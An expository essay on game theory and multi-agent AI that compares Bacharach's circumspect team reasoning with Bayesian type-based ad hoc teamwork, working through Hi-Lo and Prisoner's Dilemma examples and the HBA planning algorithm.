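# Circumspect team reasoning as Bayesian type-based ad hoc teamwork

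## The coordination problem with an unfamiliar partner

In team reasoning, a person works out which combination of actions would be best for the team and then does their own part in it. Economists and philosophers developed the idea because standard game theory fails to account for some ordinary cases of cooperation. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem in artificial intelligence of building an agent that cooperates with teammates it has never trained with.

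In both fields, an agent can't be sure in advance how an unfamiliar partner will act. The economist Michael Bacharach addressed this with *circumspect* team reasoning, a version for cases where some partners may not be reasoning as team members. Many ad hoc teamwork researchers instead give the agent a set of *types*, which are hypotheses about how a partner behaves, and the agent updates how likely it considers each type as the partner acts. Two small games illustrate the difficulty.

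### The Hi-Lo game

In a Hi-Lo game two players earn something only if they choose the same option, and one option pays both of them more. Bacharach's everyday version, which the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* reproduce, has two people each clicking on A or B. They get £100 each if both click on A, £1 each if both click on B, and nothing if they differ. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, use smaller numbers:

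| | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff, and the second is Player 2's. Nearly everyone who looks at the table thinks both players should choose high, but this conclusion is hard to derive.

In standard game theory, each player chooses a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff when the player takes the partner's behaviour as given. Let p be the probability Player 1 assigns to Player 2 choosing high. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2p from choosing high and 1 − p from choosing low, so high is the best response if p is above 1/3 and low is the best response if p is below 1/3.

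Player 1 therefore needs a value for p. Player 1 knows only that Player 2 is rational and knows the game, which means that Player 2 is doing the same calculation with q, the probability that Player 1 will choose high. Player 2 will choose high if q is above 1/3. To find p, Player 1 must first find q, but q depends on what Player 2 thinks about p, and further reasoning only adds more layers. An expectation that both will choose high would support itself, as would an expectation that both will choose low. Both pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. Both players prefer the high equilibrium, but this gives Player 1 no reason to choose high unless Player 2 will too. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that no valid chain of reasoning takes perfectly rational players to high, though many people find this incredible.

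The problem is easy to solve if we relax the assumption of perfect rationality. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 is as likely to choose one option as the other. Then p is 1/2, and Player 1's best response is high, which has an expected payoff of 1 against 0.5 for low. Cognitive hierarchy theory builds on this idea. Each player best responds to a partner one level less sophisticated, and in the early versions players at the bottom level pick at random. Gold and Sugden grant that such theories predict high, but they find it unsatisfactory to have to assume a flaw in somebody's rationality to explain behaviour in such a transparent game.

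### Simple team reasoning

Gold and Sugden's alternative is to change the question from "what should I do?" to "what should we do?". They write the reasoning out as a schema, with premises and a conclusion. From the viewpoint of one member of a group S it runs roughly as follows:

1. I belong to S.
2. Everyone in S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in S.
3. Everyone in S wants the team payoff U to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge in S.
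4. One combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other, and this is common knowledge in S.

Therefore I should do my part in A.

Premise 1 is that the reasoner belongs to the group. In premise 2, to identify with a group is to think of it as a single agent with a single objective. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Premise 3 gives the objective, U, which assigns each outcome a number measuring how good it is for the team as a whole. Premise 4 requires a unique best combination, so the schema yields no conclusion when two combinations tie for best.

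In the Hi-Lo game the two players' payoffs are always equal, so we can let U be their common payoff. U is 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low and 0 otherwise. The pair (high, high) uniquely maximizes U, so each player concludes that they should choose high. The argument doesn't use the probability p. A team reasoner may well expect the partner to choose high, but this expectation follows from the premises and isn't needed to reach the conclusion.

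Gold and Sugden report an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley, unpublished when they wrote, in which 54 of 56 Dutch students chose high in each of two Hi-Lo games. High paid ten times as much as low in one game, and the ratio was 10 to 9 in the other. The students chose high equally often in both, even though a best responder needs p to be above only 1/11 in the first game but above 9/19, nearly a half, in the second. This doesn't settle how the students were reasoning, because someone who expected the partner to pick at random would have p at exactly 1/2, which is enough in both games.

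Experimenters have therefore looked for games where the two explanations predict different choices. Thom and colleagues describe one, due to Thomas Schelling, with four cards worth 10, 10, 10 and 9, where two players score only if they pick the same card and cannot tell the tens apart. The best response to a partner who picks at random is to take a ten. But two players who both go for a ten match only one time in three, for an expected payoff of about 3.3, while two who both pick the nine are sure of 9, so team reasoners pick the nine. Results from such tests have been mixed. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) argues that much of the data on coordination might fit team reasoning, but that best-responding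 to random choice is a "less exotic" explanation.

Familiarity with the partner may also affect which kind of reasoning people use. In a laboratory experiment, Thom and colleagues had participants play coordination games of this sort with either a friend or a stranger. A cluster analysis classed 46.4% of those playing with strangers as following a team reasoning strategy, compared with 20.6% of those playing with friends. The researchers suggest that friends may have used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices, which would be best-response reasoning with a better-informed p. This is weak evidence at best, because the cluster analysis was done after the fact and playing with a friend rather than a stranger had no significant effect on the main measures.

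### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the weak premise

The second game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

Here best-response reasoning gives a single answer, which is to defect whatever p is. Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of −3 if the partner defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Yet Gold and Sugden cite a review of experiments in which people played such games once, anonymously and for money, and typically 40 to 50% of them cooperated.

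Let the team payoff U be the average of the two players' payoffs, as in one of Gold and Sugden's examples. Then U is 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0.5 if one cooperates and the other defects. Joint cooperation uniquely maximizes U, so simple team reasoning leads both players to cooperate. The game theorist Ken Binmore regards any such conclusion as a mistake, because a rational player defects if the numbers in the table really capture what the players want. Gold and Sugden answer that the numbers capture what each player wants *as an individual agent*. Binmore's argument doesn't apply to a player who identifies with the pair, because that player is pursuing U.

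Caring about U isn't enough to ensure cooperation. If both players want U to be as high as possible but each still reasons alone, by best response, cooperating is worth 3p + 0.5(1 − p) and defecting 0.5p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better only if p is above 1/6. The players are now in something very like a Hi-Lo game, and their reasoning is circular again. Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, proves that some change to the payoffs can mimic any theory that predicts what players will choose. The change is to give every player a payoff of 1 if they all do what the theory predicts and 0 otherwise. Since this works for every theory, getting the same choices out of altered payoffs can't show that team reasoning is really individual reasoning.

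The problem with an unfamiliar partner is premise 2, the common knowledge that everyone identifies with the team. A stranger in the Prisoner's Dilemma may see only the chance of getting 4, or the danger of getting −3, and never think of the two players as a team. If a team member cooperates and the partner defects, the team payoff is 0.5, which is lower than the 1 from joint defection. Simple team reasoning doesn't recommend cooperating in this case, because premise 2 is false, but it gives the team member no other guidance. Gold and Sugden acknowledge that the premise is sometimes unrealistic, and Bacharach's circumspect version replaces it with a probability, ω, that any given player is a team member.

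### Ad hoc teamwork

Programmers usually build a team of robots or software agents together and can settle beforehand who does what. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) pointed out that agents from different developers would increasingly have to work together without this preparation. They compared this to a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several passers-by all want to help but share no language and don't know who has a phone or who is trained in first aid. They challenged computer scientists to create an agent that could collaborate "efficiently and robustly" with unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute.

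They also proposed a way to measure success by comparing two candidate agents. An evaluator starts with a pool of possible teammates and a set of tasks. The evaluator draws a task, then draws from the pool a team that can perform it to some minimum standard, and removes one member at random. Each candidate in turn fills the empty place, and the evaluator records the team's score. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool, though a different pool could reverse the ranking.

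This procedure measures the whole team's performance but changes only one member. Stone and colleagues stress that an ad hoc team agent is "fundamentally an individual agent", and that its teammates need not know they are in a team. The simplest case they discuss is a repeated game with common payoffs and a teammate who follows a fixed, possibly random strategy. The agent should learn that strategy and play the best response to it. In the Hi-Lo game, this means choosing low with a partner who always chooses low, however much better (high, high) would be.

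The definition has changed little since. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three key assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and teammates who behave collaboratively. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the definition allows agents to have separate rewards, but that the vast majority of work gives them all the same one. The Hi-Lo game fits these assumptions well, but a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma fits them less well, even if the ad hoc agent itself is maximising U.

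*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) presents its benchmark as a test of whether language models have learned ad hoc teamwork without being specifically trained for it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found agents that treated the convention they had chosen as the one "natural" choice and often failed to coordinate, even when the same model played both roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for two-player games, in which copies of one model, each aware that its counterpart was a copy, did better than a Nash equilibrium baseline in most kinds of game. The advantage was much less reliable in larger teams, and a known copy is a far easier partner than a stranger.

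### Types and beliefs

One common method in ad hoc teamwork starts by guessing how an unfamiliar partner might behave. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, trace the method to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who introduced types in the 1960s to model what players don't know about each other. They define a type as a complete hypothesis about a partner's behaviour, and think of it as a black-box program that takes the interaction history and outputs a probability for each action the partner could take next. An expert can write the types by hand, or a program can learn them from past data.

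The agent begins with a prior, a probability for each type before it has seen the partner do anything. After watching the partner act, it uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior:

posterior of a type = (prior of the type × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all types)

The likelihood is the probability that a partner of that type would have acted as this partner did.

Suppose an agent plays the Hi-Lo game repeatedly with a stranger and considers two types of partner. A *mostly-high* partner chooses high with probability 0.9 each round, and a *mostly-low* partner chooses it with probability 0.1. The agent's prior is 0.2 for mostly-high and 0.8 for mostly-low, so the probability that the partner chooses high in the first round is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. This is below 1/3, so the agent's best response is low, which has an expected payoff of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for high.

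Now the stranger chooses high. The posterior for mostly-high is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and the probability of high in the next round rises to about 0.65. High now has an expected payoff of about 1.31 and low about 0.35, so a single observation has changed the best response. (This looks only one round ahead. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, also takes later rounds into account.)

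The agent avoids the circular reasoning in the Hi-Lo game because it starts with a value for p. In a one-shot game it has nothing to observe, so that value comes entirely from the prior, and with the prior above it would choose low. A simple team reasoner would choose high without needing p. When premise 2 fails, however, the team reasoner also needs the probability that the partner is a team member, which looks a lot like a prior over two types. No published work seems to complete this comparison, although both sides are defined exactly enough to make it possible. Is circumspect team reasoning just a best response to a belief about the partner's type, or can two agents with the same beliefs and the same team payoff still choose differently?

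## Circumspect team reasoning and the chance that a partner does not team reason

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may see the game as a problem for the pair and want to maximize the team payoff U, but not know whether the partner sees it that way too. Bacharach (1999) modelled this situation as an "unreliable team interaction". The idea became circumspect team reasoning in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Bacharach died before finishing and which Gold and Sugden edited.

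### The circumspect schema

Gold and Sugden describe the reasoning using two sets of people, S and T. S is the group that team reasoners identify with, which here is the pair of players. T is the team, which consists of the members of S who actually identify with S. T may contain both players, one or neither. Each player independently has the same probability, ω, of being in T. This probability is called the reliability and must be above zero.

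Nobody knows in advance who will be in T, so the plan has to be a *protocol*, which lists an action for each member of S to take if they turn out to be a team member. Under the protocol (cooperate, cooperate), Player 1 cooperates if they are a team member and otherwise does whatever a non-member does.

The knowledge requirement also changes, because a non-member may not be thinking about a team at all, so facts about the team can't be common knowledge throughout S. Gold and Sugden replace this requirement with *T-conditional common knowledge*. A fact is T-conditional common knowledge if it is true, everyone in T knows it, everyone in T knows that any other player who is in T knows it, and so on. Their example is an underground organisation whose recruits each know only a few fellow members, but all take an oath that they believe to be common to the whole organisation. A recruit couldn't list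 the other members, but knows that anyone who is a member knows the oath.

The schema then runs roughly as follows:

1. I am a member of T.
2. Everyone in T identifies with S, and this is T-conditional common knowledge.
3. Everyone in T wants U to be as high as possible, and this is T-conditional common knowledge.
4. Protocol P gives a higher expected U than any other, given what non-members do, and this is T-conditional common knowledge.

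Therefore I should do my part in P.

If ω is 1, everyone is a member and this amounts to simple team reasoning.

Premise 2 has members identify with S, although T contains the people they will actually be cooperating with. Gold and Sugden explain that for Bacharach, identifying with a group is a person's psychological response to a situation. It has to come first, because there is no team until people have identified with something. Identifying with S affects the payoffs, since U measures what is good for everyone in S, including people outside T. When a team member cooperates and the partner defects, the defector's 4 counts towards U just as much as the cooperator's −3.

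An older idea covers the case where members know exactly who the non-members are. Donald Regan argued in 1980 that each of us should cooperate "with whoever else is co-operating" to bring about the best consequences, given what everyone else does. Bacharach called this *restricted* team reasoning. In a two-player game, the players can use simple team reasoning if the partner is a member. If not, T has only one member, whose part is the best response to the partner with U as the payoff, which means defecting against a known defector.

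Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, reports that Bacharach preferred the circumspect version because it is more general. People often don't know whether others will identify with the group, or what those who don't identify will do. The schema deals with the first uncertainty through ω, but members still need a shared view of how non-members behave, which is hard to establish in some games.

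### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gold and Sugden assume that non-members reason as individuals and so defect. With U as the average payoff, joint cooperation is worth 3, joint defection 1, and cooperation by one player only 0.5. The protocols have these expected team payoffs:

- **(defect, defect)** gives 1, because everyone defects whether or not they are a member.
- **(cooperate, defect)** gives 0.5ω + (1 − ω), or 1 − 0.5ω. The reverse protocol gives the same.
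- **(cooperate, cooperate)** gives 3ω² + 0.5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)², which simplifies to 3ω² − ω + 1. The three terms cover the cases of two members, one member and none.

| ω | (cooperate, cooperate) | (cooperate, defect) | (defect, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.12 | 0.60 | 1 |

Having only one player cooperate is always worse than joint defection. Joint cooperation is better than joint defection when 3ω² > ω, that is, when ω > 1/3. At ω = 1/3 the two tie, so no protocol is uniquely best and premise 4 fails.

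Gold and Sugden give the general rule. Rescale U so that joint cooperation is worth 1 and joint defection 0, and let f be the value of the mixed outcome on this scale. Joint cooperation is then worth ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)f. If f is below 0, this is at least 0 when

ω ≥ 2f ÷ (2f − 1).

Here f = (0.5 − 1)/2 = −1/4, which gives 1/3 again. If f is 0 or more, the team loses nothing when only one member cooperates, so joint cooperation is the best protocol for every ω.

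A small change in payoffs can have this effect. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, a set of lecture slides, use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the lone cooperator gets 0 instead of −3. The mixed outcome then has an average payoff of 2, so f is 1/2 and a member should cooperate however unlikely it is that the partner is a member. (The slides also give a threshold of 1/3, citing Bacharach's 1999 paper, but this requires f to be −1/4 and doesn't fit the payoffs printed beside it.)

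The value of f also depends on what the team cares about. Gold notes that Bacharach didn't require U to be the average. He expected it to rise whenever some players gain and none lose, and probably to reflect some principle of fairness. If members dislike unequal outcomes enough to value the mixed outcome at 0 instead of 0.5, f falls to −1/2 and the threshold rises to 1/2.

The calculation is strange because a member using it already knows that they are a member, but it includes cases where they aren't. If we leave those cases out, the probability that both players are members is ω instead of ω², and joint cooperation is worth 3ω + 0.5(1 − ω). This is more than 1 whenever ω is above 1/5, so the two methods disagree when ω is, say, 1/4.

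With ω at 1/4, Player 1 is a member in four of every 16 pairs on average, and in one of these four Player 2 is a member too. If members cooperate rather than defect, the total U of these four pairs rises from 4 to 4.5. But in three other pairs only Player 2 is a member, and their total falls from 3 to 1.5. Over all 16 pairs, total U is 15 if members cooperate and 16 if they defect. A protocol is a policy for both players, so it seems right to count all the pairs, as Bacharach's calculation does. Pacuit and Roy also calculate expected payoffs as they stand before anyone knows who is a member. They list as an open question what is rational for players who already know their own status.

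Bacharach used the model to explain why sizeable proportions of people choose each action in one-shot experiments. The model also implies that the cooperation rate should be ω if ω is above the threshold and zero if it is below, since non-members always defect. With a threshold of 1/3, the typical rate of 40 to 50% is possible but a rate of 20% isn't, assuming that members know ω and average the payoffs. Gold and Sugden's example has payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, which give f = −1/2 and a threshold of 1/2. With that threshold, the model can't explain even a rate of 45%.

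### The Hi-Lo game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a non-member defects whatever they expect their partner to do. In Hi-Lo, no action is best against every partner, so the members' choice depends on what they think non-members do. Gold and Sugden don't apply the circumspect schema to Hi-Lo, but the same method works.

Let r be the probability that a non-member chooses high. If the protocol is for members to choose high, each player chooses high with probability h = ω + (1 − ω)r, and the expected team payoff is 2h² + (1 − h)². If the protocol is for members to choose low, the payoff formula is the same, but h = (1 − ω)r. A protocol in which one member chooses high and the other chooses low is never the best.

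First suppose non-members pick at random, so r is 1/2. High is worth (3 + 2ω + 3ω²) ÷ 4 and low is worth (3 − 2ω + 3ω²) ÷ 4. The difference is ω, so members should choose high however few of them there are.

If non-members always choose low, high is worth 3ω² − 2ω + 1 and low is worth 1 for certain. High is therefore better only when ω is above 2/3, and the two are tied at 2/3. At ω = 0.5, for example, high is worth 0.75. The Prisoner's Dilemma formula gives the same threshold, because f is −1 for a mismatch in Hi-Lo.

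Between these cases, the threshold falls as non-members become more likely to choose high. For r below 1/3, the threshold is (2 − 6r) ÷ (3 − 6r). If non-members choose high a fifth of the time, for example, members should choose high when ω is above about 0.44. Once r reaches 1/3, high is best at every ω.

In Bacharach's 1999 model, non-members' behaviour is part of the equilibrium. As Pacuit and Roy present the model, each player has a type, which is the team that the player acts for. A non-member acts for a team of one. A common prior gives the probability of each combination of types. In equilibrium, each team's protocol maximises that team's expected payoff, given the other teams' protocols.

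In this model ω is a prior over types, but these types contain less information than the types in ad hoc teamwork, which specify how likely the partner is to take each action. A player's type in Bacharach's sense specifies only whose payoff the player is trying to maximise, so we still have to work out what they will do.

In Hi-Lo, the model allows a bad equilibrium. Suppose non-members expect everyone to choose low, and so choose low themselves. If ω is below 2/3, members do best by choosing low too, which makes the non-members' expectation correct. If ω is above 2/3, members choose high whatever non-members do. A non-member who understands this expects the partner to choose high with a probability above 2/3. High is the best response whenever that probability is above 1/3, so non-members choose high too. A large enough share of team reasoners can therefore lead everyone to choose high,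 but a small share may have to follow a bad convention.

### Where ω comes from

For Bacharach, ω is the probability that a psychological process leads a person to identify with the group. A *frame* is the set of concepts a person uses to think about a situation. People don't choose their frames, and they can only team reason if their frame includes the concept "we". If "we" comes to mind, the person identifies with the group.

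Bacharach thought that Hi-Lo normally prompts players to think in terms of "we" and that the Prisoner's Dilemma does so less reliably. He compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Some people find it obvious that cooperating is the only rational choice, and others are equally sure about defecting. On Bacharach's account, both groups are right about the problem as they see it.

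Smerilli (2014), in *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning*, describes Bacharach's attempts to explain what makes ω high or low. One was the *interdependence hypothesis*, which says that people tend to identify with a group when they perceive that they would all prefer some other outcome, that they can reach it together but nobody can be sure of reaching it alone, and that individual reasoning may leave them where they are. These conditions hold in both games, so the hypothesis can't explain why ω would be lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bacharach explained the difference by suggesting that a player might be struck by the thought of a *double-cross*, in which the partner defects because they expect the player to cooperate.

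Smerilli points out that this explanation doesn't fit well with the rest of the theory. To fear a double-cross, a player has to imagine both players thinking as a team and the partner then abandoning the team for individual gain. But Bacharach's players see the game in one frame at a time, and a player in the "we" frame can't imagine returning to the "I" frame. Smerilli therefore proposes a model in which players can have both frames in mind and switch between them.

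Another suggestion was that ω rises with the "harmony of interest" between the players. Tan and Zizzo, whose work Smerilli discusses, measure something similar using the correlation between the players' payoffs across outcomes. The correlation is 1 in the Hi-Lo game and about −0.70 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which agrees with Bacharach's ranking of the two games. But a correlation isn't a probability, so we can't use it to determine whether ω in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.3 or 0.4. Bacharach acknowledged in 1999 that having to take ω as given was an "important lacuna" in the theory.

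Members also need to know ω. Bacharach proposed that someone who comes to see a game as a problem "for us" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way, and that this makes ω common knowledge among members. This seems to me the least secure part of the account.

Suppose Player 1 senses that ω is 0.4 and Player 2 senses that it is 0.3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 will find joint cooperation best and Player 2 joint defection. Premise 4 is then false, and the schema supports no conclusion for either of them. They need to know that they are on the same side of 1/3, but they don't need to agree on an exact number.

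Gold quotes a footnote in which Bacharach notes that someone might identify with the group but still not team reason. In that case, ω is the probability of identifying multiplied by the probability that identifying leads to team reasoning. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, ω is 0.4. But another 40% of players would then care about the team while reasoning as individuals, and we couldn't assume that they defect.

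### Sugden's demand for assurance

In Robert Sugden's rival theory of team reasoning, people take part only if they have assurance that others will too. Circumspect team reasoning doesn't provide this assurance. In Pacuit and Roy's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a member who is 99% sure that the partner will defect should still cooperate. The member will almost certainly get 0 while the partner gets 4, but the average of 2 is better than the 1 from joint defection.

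The problem is milder but remains when the lone cooperator gets −3. At ω = 0.4, the best protocol is joint cooperation, with an expected U of 1.08. A member who follows it has an expected individual payoff of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−3) = −0.6, compared with 1 from joint defection. Gold explains that for Sugden, the point of team reasoning is mutual advantage, so it shouldn't leave people worse off by their own standards.

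Sugden's alternative is *mutually assured* team reasoning. Someone has *reason to believe* a claim if it follows from things they accept, by rules of inference they accept. There is *reciprocal* reason to believe something about the members of a group if each has reason to believe it of the others, each has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it of the rest, and so on. This leaves out beliefs about oneself, so players don't have to assume the choice they are trying to make. Gold and Sugden's schema is roughly:

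1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S, and I acknowledge U as the group's objective.
3. The members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that the others do the same.
4. They also have reciprocal reason to believe that the others accept this schema and act on it.
5. They have common reason to believe that one combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.

Therefore I should do my part in A.

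Premise 4 refers to the schema itself, which looks circular. Gold and Sugden compare the schema to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. Each country commits itself on signing but doesn't have to act until the others have signed. Assurance could come from public promises or experience, such as living in a place where strangers generally give directions when asked. The word "acknowledge" in premise 2 is deliberate, because Sugden's team reasoners are ready to do their part in pursuing U but don't necessarily want to pursue it if others won't.

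Bacharach could best reply that the near-certain free rider is a problem with U, not with the circumspect schema. A member cooperates at very low ω only if f is 0 or more, which means that the team considers one player exploiting the other no worse than joint defection. If the team considers exploitation worse, f is negative and members defect when ω is below a threshold, which gets closer to 1 as f falls.

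Requiring full assurance also has a drawback. Suppose a member in Hi-Lo thinks that the partner is a team member with probability 0.95 and would otherwise pick at random. High is the better choice, but mutually assured team reasoning gives no guidance because the member can't be sure of the partner. Sugden's schema describes reciprocity better, but it is of little use with a stranger. Bacharach's schema can be used with a stranger, but members who follow it will sometimes cooperate with people who exploit them, as happens in the experiments he wanted to explain.

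### Roth's objection

In *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, the philosopher Roth asks what entitles a team reasoner to assume that others are team reasoning too. If a player in Hi-Lo has good evidence that their partner team reasons, they can predict that the partner will choose high. High is then the best response, and the player doesn't need team reasoning to choose it. Without such evidence, it isn't clear why the player should rely on the assumption. Roth's solution is that team reasoning itself entitles a player to presume that others reason the same way, unless there is evidence that they don't.

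The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because knowing that the partner is a team reasoner doesn't by itself tell a player what the partner will do. To predict that the partner will choose high, the player has to work out which combination is best for the team and assume that the partner has done the same. One player can best respond to a partner's team reasoning, but if both only best respond, neither has a basis for predicting the other's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prediction doesn't replace team reasoning even for one player. A player who expects the partner to cooperate still gets more individually by defecting, and a player who best responds with U as the payoff has a threshold of 1/6 instead of 1/3.

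Using evidence about ω also needn't restart the regress in Hi-Lo, which arises because each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to choose. In Bacharach's theory, whether the "we" frame comes to mind doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about choices, so a player can estimate ω without first solving the game. This defence works only if frames are independent of expectations, and Bacharach wasn't consistent about that. Smerilli quotes an early paper in which he suggested that people are more likely to reason as group members the more they think their coplayers are inclined to. The fear of a double-cross also depends on what the partner expects. If ω depends on what players think ω is, several values may be self-fulfilling, in which case the players face another coordination problem.

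Roth's question about entitlement is harder to answer for circumspect team reasoning than for the simple version. A default presumption might justify treating a partner in Hi-Lo as a team reasoner, but it can't justify setting ω at 0.4 instead of 0.3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that difference determines whether a member should cooperate, so the member needs evidence, either from how often people cooperate in similar games or from what this partner has done before.

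## Best responding to a belief over partner types: the HBA algorithm

When two players meet repeatedly, each can learn about the other from their actions. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes an algorithm for doing this, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which they first published in 2013. HBA combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's planning method, so the agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff over all the rounds ahead, not just the next one.

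### The stochastic Bayesian game

HBA is designed for a model that combines two older ones. In Harsanyi's *Bayesian game*, each player has a private type, but the game has no states and no passage of time. In Lloyd Shapley's *stochastic game*, the players' actions move the game from one state to another, but nobody has a type. A *stochastic Bayesian game* has both. It consists of:

- a set of states S, with an initial state and some terminal states where the game ends
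- a set of players, where each player i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a space of types Θᵢ
- a payoff function uᵢ(s, a, θᵢ), which gives player i's payoff in state s if the players take the joint action a and player i has type θᵢ
- a strategy πᵢ(H, aᵢ, θᵢ), which gives the probability that player i takes action aᵢ after history H if player i has type θᵢ
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after joint action a
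- a type distribution Υ, which gives the probability of each combination of types.

At each step, every player receives a type drawn from Υ and learns only their own. The players then choose their actions simultaneously and receive their payoffs, and the game moves to the next state. They all see the states and one another's actions. A type distribution is *pure* if each player's type is always the same from step to step, and *mixed* otherwise.

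The history H contains everything that has happened so far, so a single type can describe a partner who learns, retaliates or copies. A repeated Hi-Lo game is a simple case with only one state, so the transition function never changes the state.

In Harsanyi's games, all players know the possible types and their distribution Υ. An agent using HBA knows neither, so it uses a set of hypothesised types, with its posterior over them in place of Υ. It also doesn't try to reach an equilibrium. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy object that equilibrium concepts assume perfectly rational partners, and that players may converge on a poor equilibrium when there are several, as there are in Hi-Lo.

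### The algorithm line by line

With one partner j, HBA first uses Bayes' rule to compute Pr(θ | H), the posterior probability of each hypothesised type θ given the history H.

Next, HBA computes the expected payoff of each action aᵢ that the agent could take:

E(aᵢ, H) = Σ over θ of Pr(θ | H) × [Σ over aⱼ of πⱼ(H, aⱼ, θ) × Q(aᵢ, aⱼ, H)]

The inner sum runs over the partner's possible actions, each weighted by how likely a partner of type θ is to take it. The outer sum runs over the types and weights each type's result by its posterior probability.

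Q is the value of a pair of actions. It includes the payoff the agent gets now and the value of everything that could follow:

Q(aᵢ, aⱼ, H) = Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × [uᵢ(s, a) + γ × the highest E(aᵢ′, H′) over the agent's next actions aᵢ′]

Here a is the pair (aᵢ, aⱼ), and H′ is the history H extended by this pair and the new state s′. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later payoffs count for less. E and Q are defined in terms of each other, so the calculation expands into a tree of possible futures. Programmers often cut the tree off after a fixed number of rounds, called the planning depth.

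Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest E, choosing at random if several tie. At a depth of one round, this is the ordinary best-response calculation, with the partner's action probabilities averaged over the types.

### Exploration and the cost of looking ahead

A learning agent often has to choose between an action with a high immediate reward and one that would help it learn more. Many algorithms handle this with a separate rule, such as occasionally taking a random action. Albrecht and colleagues point out that HBA doesn't strictly need such a rule, because E already includes the effect of an action on the agent's later beliefs.

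For example, suppose the partner in Hi-Lo is equally likely to be an *always-low* type or a *copier*, who starts with low and then repeats the agent's previous choice. Both types choose low in the first round, so an agent that looks only one round ahead also chooses low.

If the agent looks five rounds ahead without discounting, always choosing low gets it 5. If it starts with high, it gets 0 in the first round. In the second round a copier will choose high and an always-low partner won't, so choosing high again is worth 1 on average. After that the agent knows the type, and gets 2 per round with a copier or 1 per round with an always-low partner. The total is 0 + 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.5, so the agent starts with high. The two plans tie if it looks four rounds ahead, and low is better if it looks fewer.

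This result depends on updating the belief inside the tree, which not every version of HBA does. *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Albrecht, 2015) gives a version in which the agent uses its current posterior for every imagined round. In the example, the agent would still give each type a probability of 1/2 even in futures where the partner had revealed their type. Each round after the first would then be worth at most 1, so starting with high would not be worthwhile at any depth. An agent using this version can plan to influence a partner, but it places no value on learning about them.

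Albrecht and colleagues add that a separate exploration rule may still help if planning depth is limited or the agent learns new types as it plays. They also assume that the partner's true type is among the hypothesised ones.

The tree grows exponentially with depth. In a game with two players and two actions each, every round has four possible pairs of actions, so there are 4ʰ possible histories at depth h. That is 1,024 at depth five and about a million at depth ten. The number grows faster with more players, actions or states.

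A shallow tree can lead to bad choices even if the agent knows the partner's type. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy 2019, dating from 2015) gives the example of a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in each of the past four rounds. An agent that looks three rounds ahead will defect, because the reward for cooperating comes later. With the payoffs used here, the agent would have to get −3 instead of 1 for four rounds before the partner began to cooperate. Recovering this loss would take another eight rounds, so the agent would need a planning depth of at least 12.

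Researchers now often avoid this problem by training a best response to each type in advance, which *RecBayes* (2025) describes as common practice. They then use type-based methods to identify the partner during play. The agent in *RecBayes* must identify both an unknown team and its task from partial observations. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model classifies the teammate's type, and the agent then follows the policy trained for that type. Other researchers have extended the stochastic Bayesian game to open teams, as *Shapley Machine* (2025) recounts.

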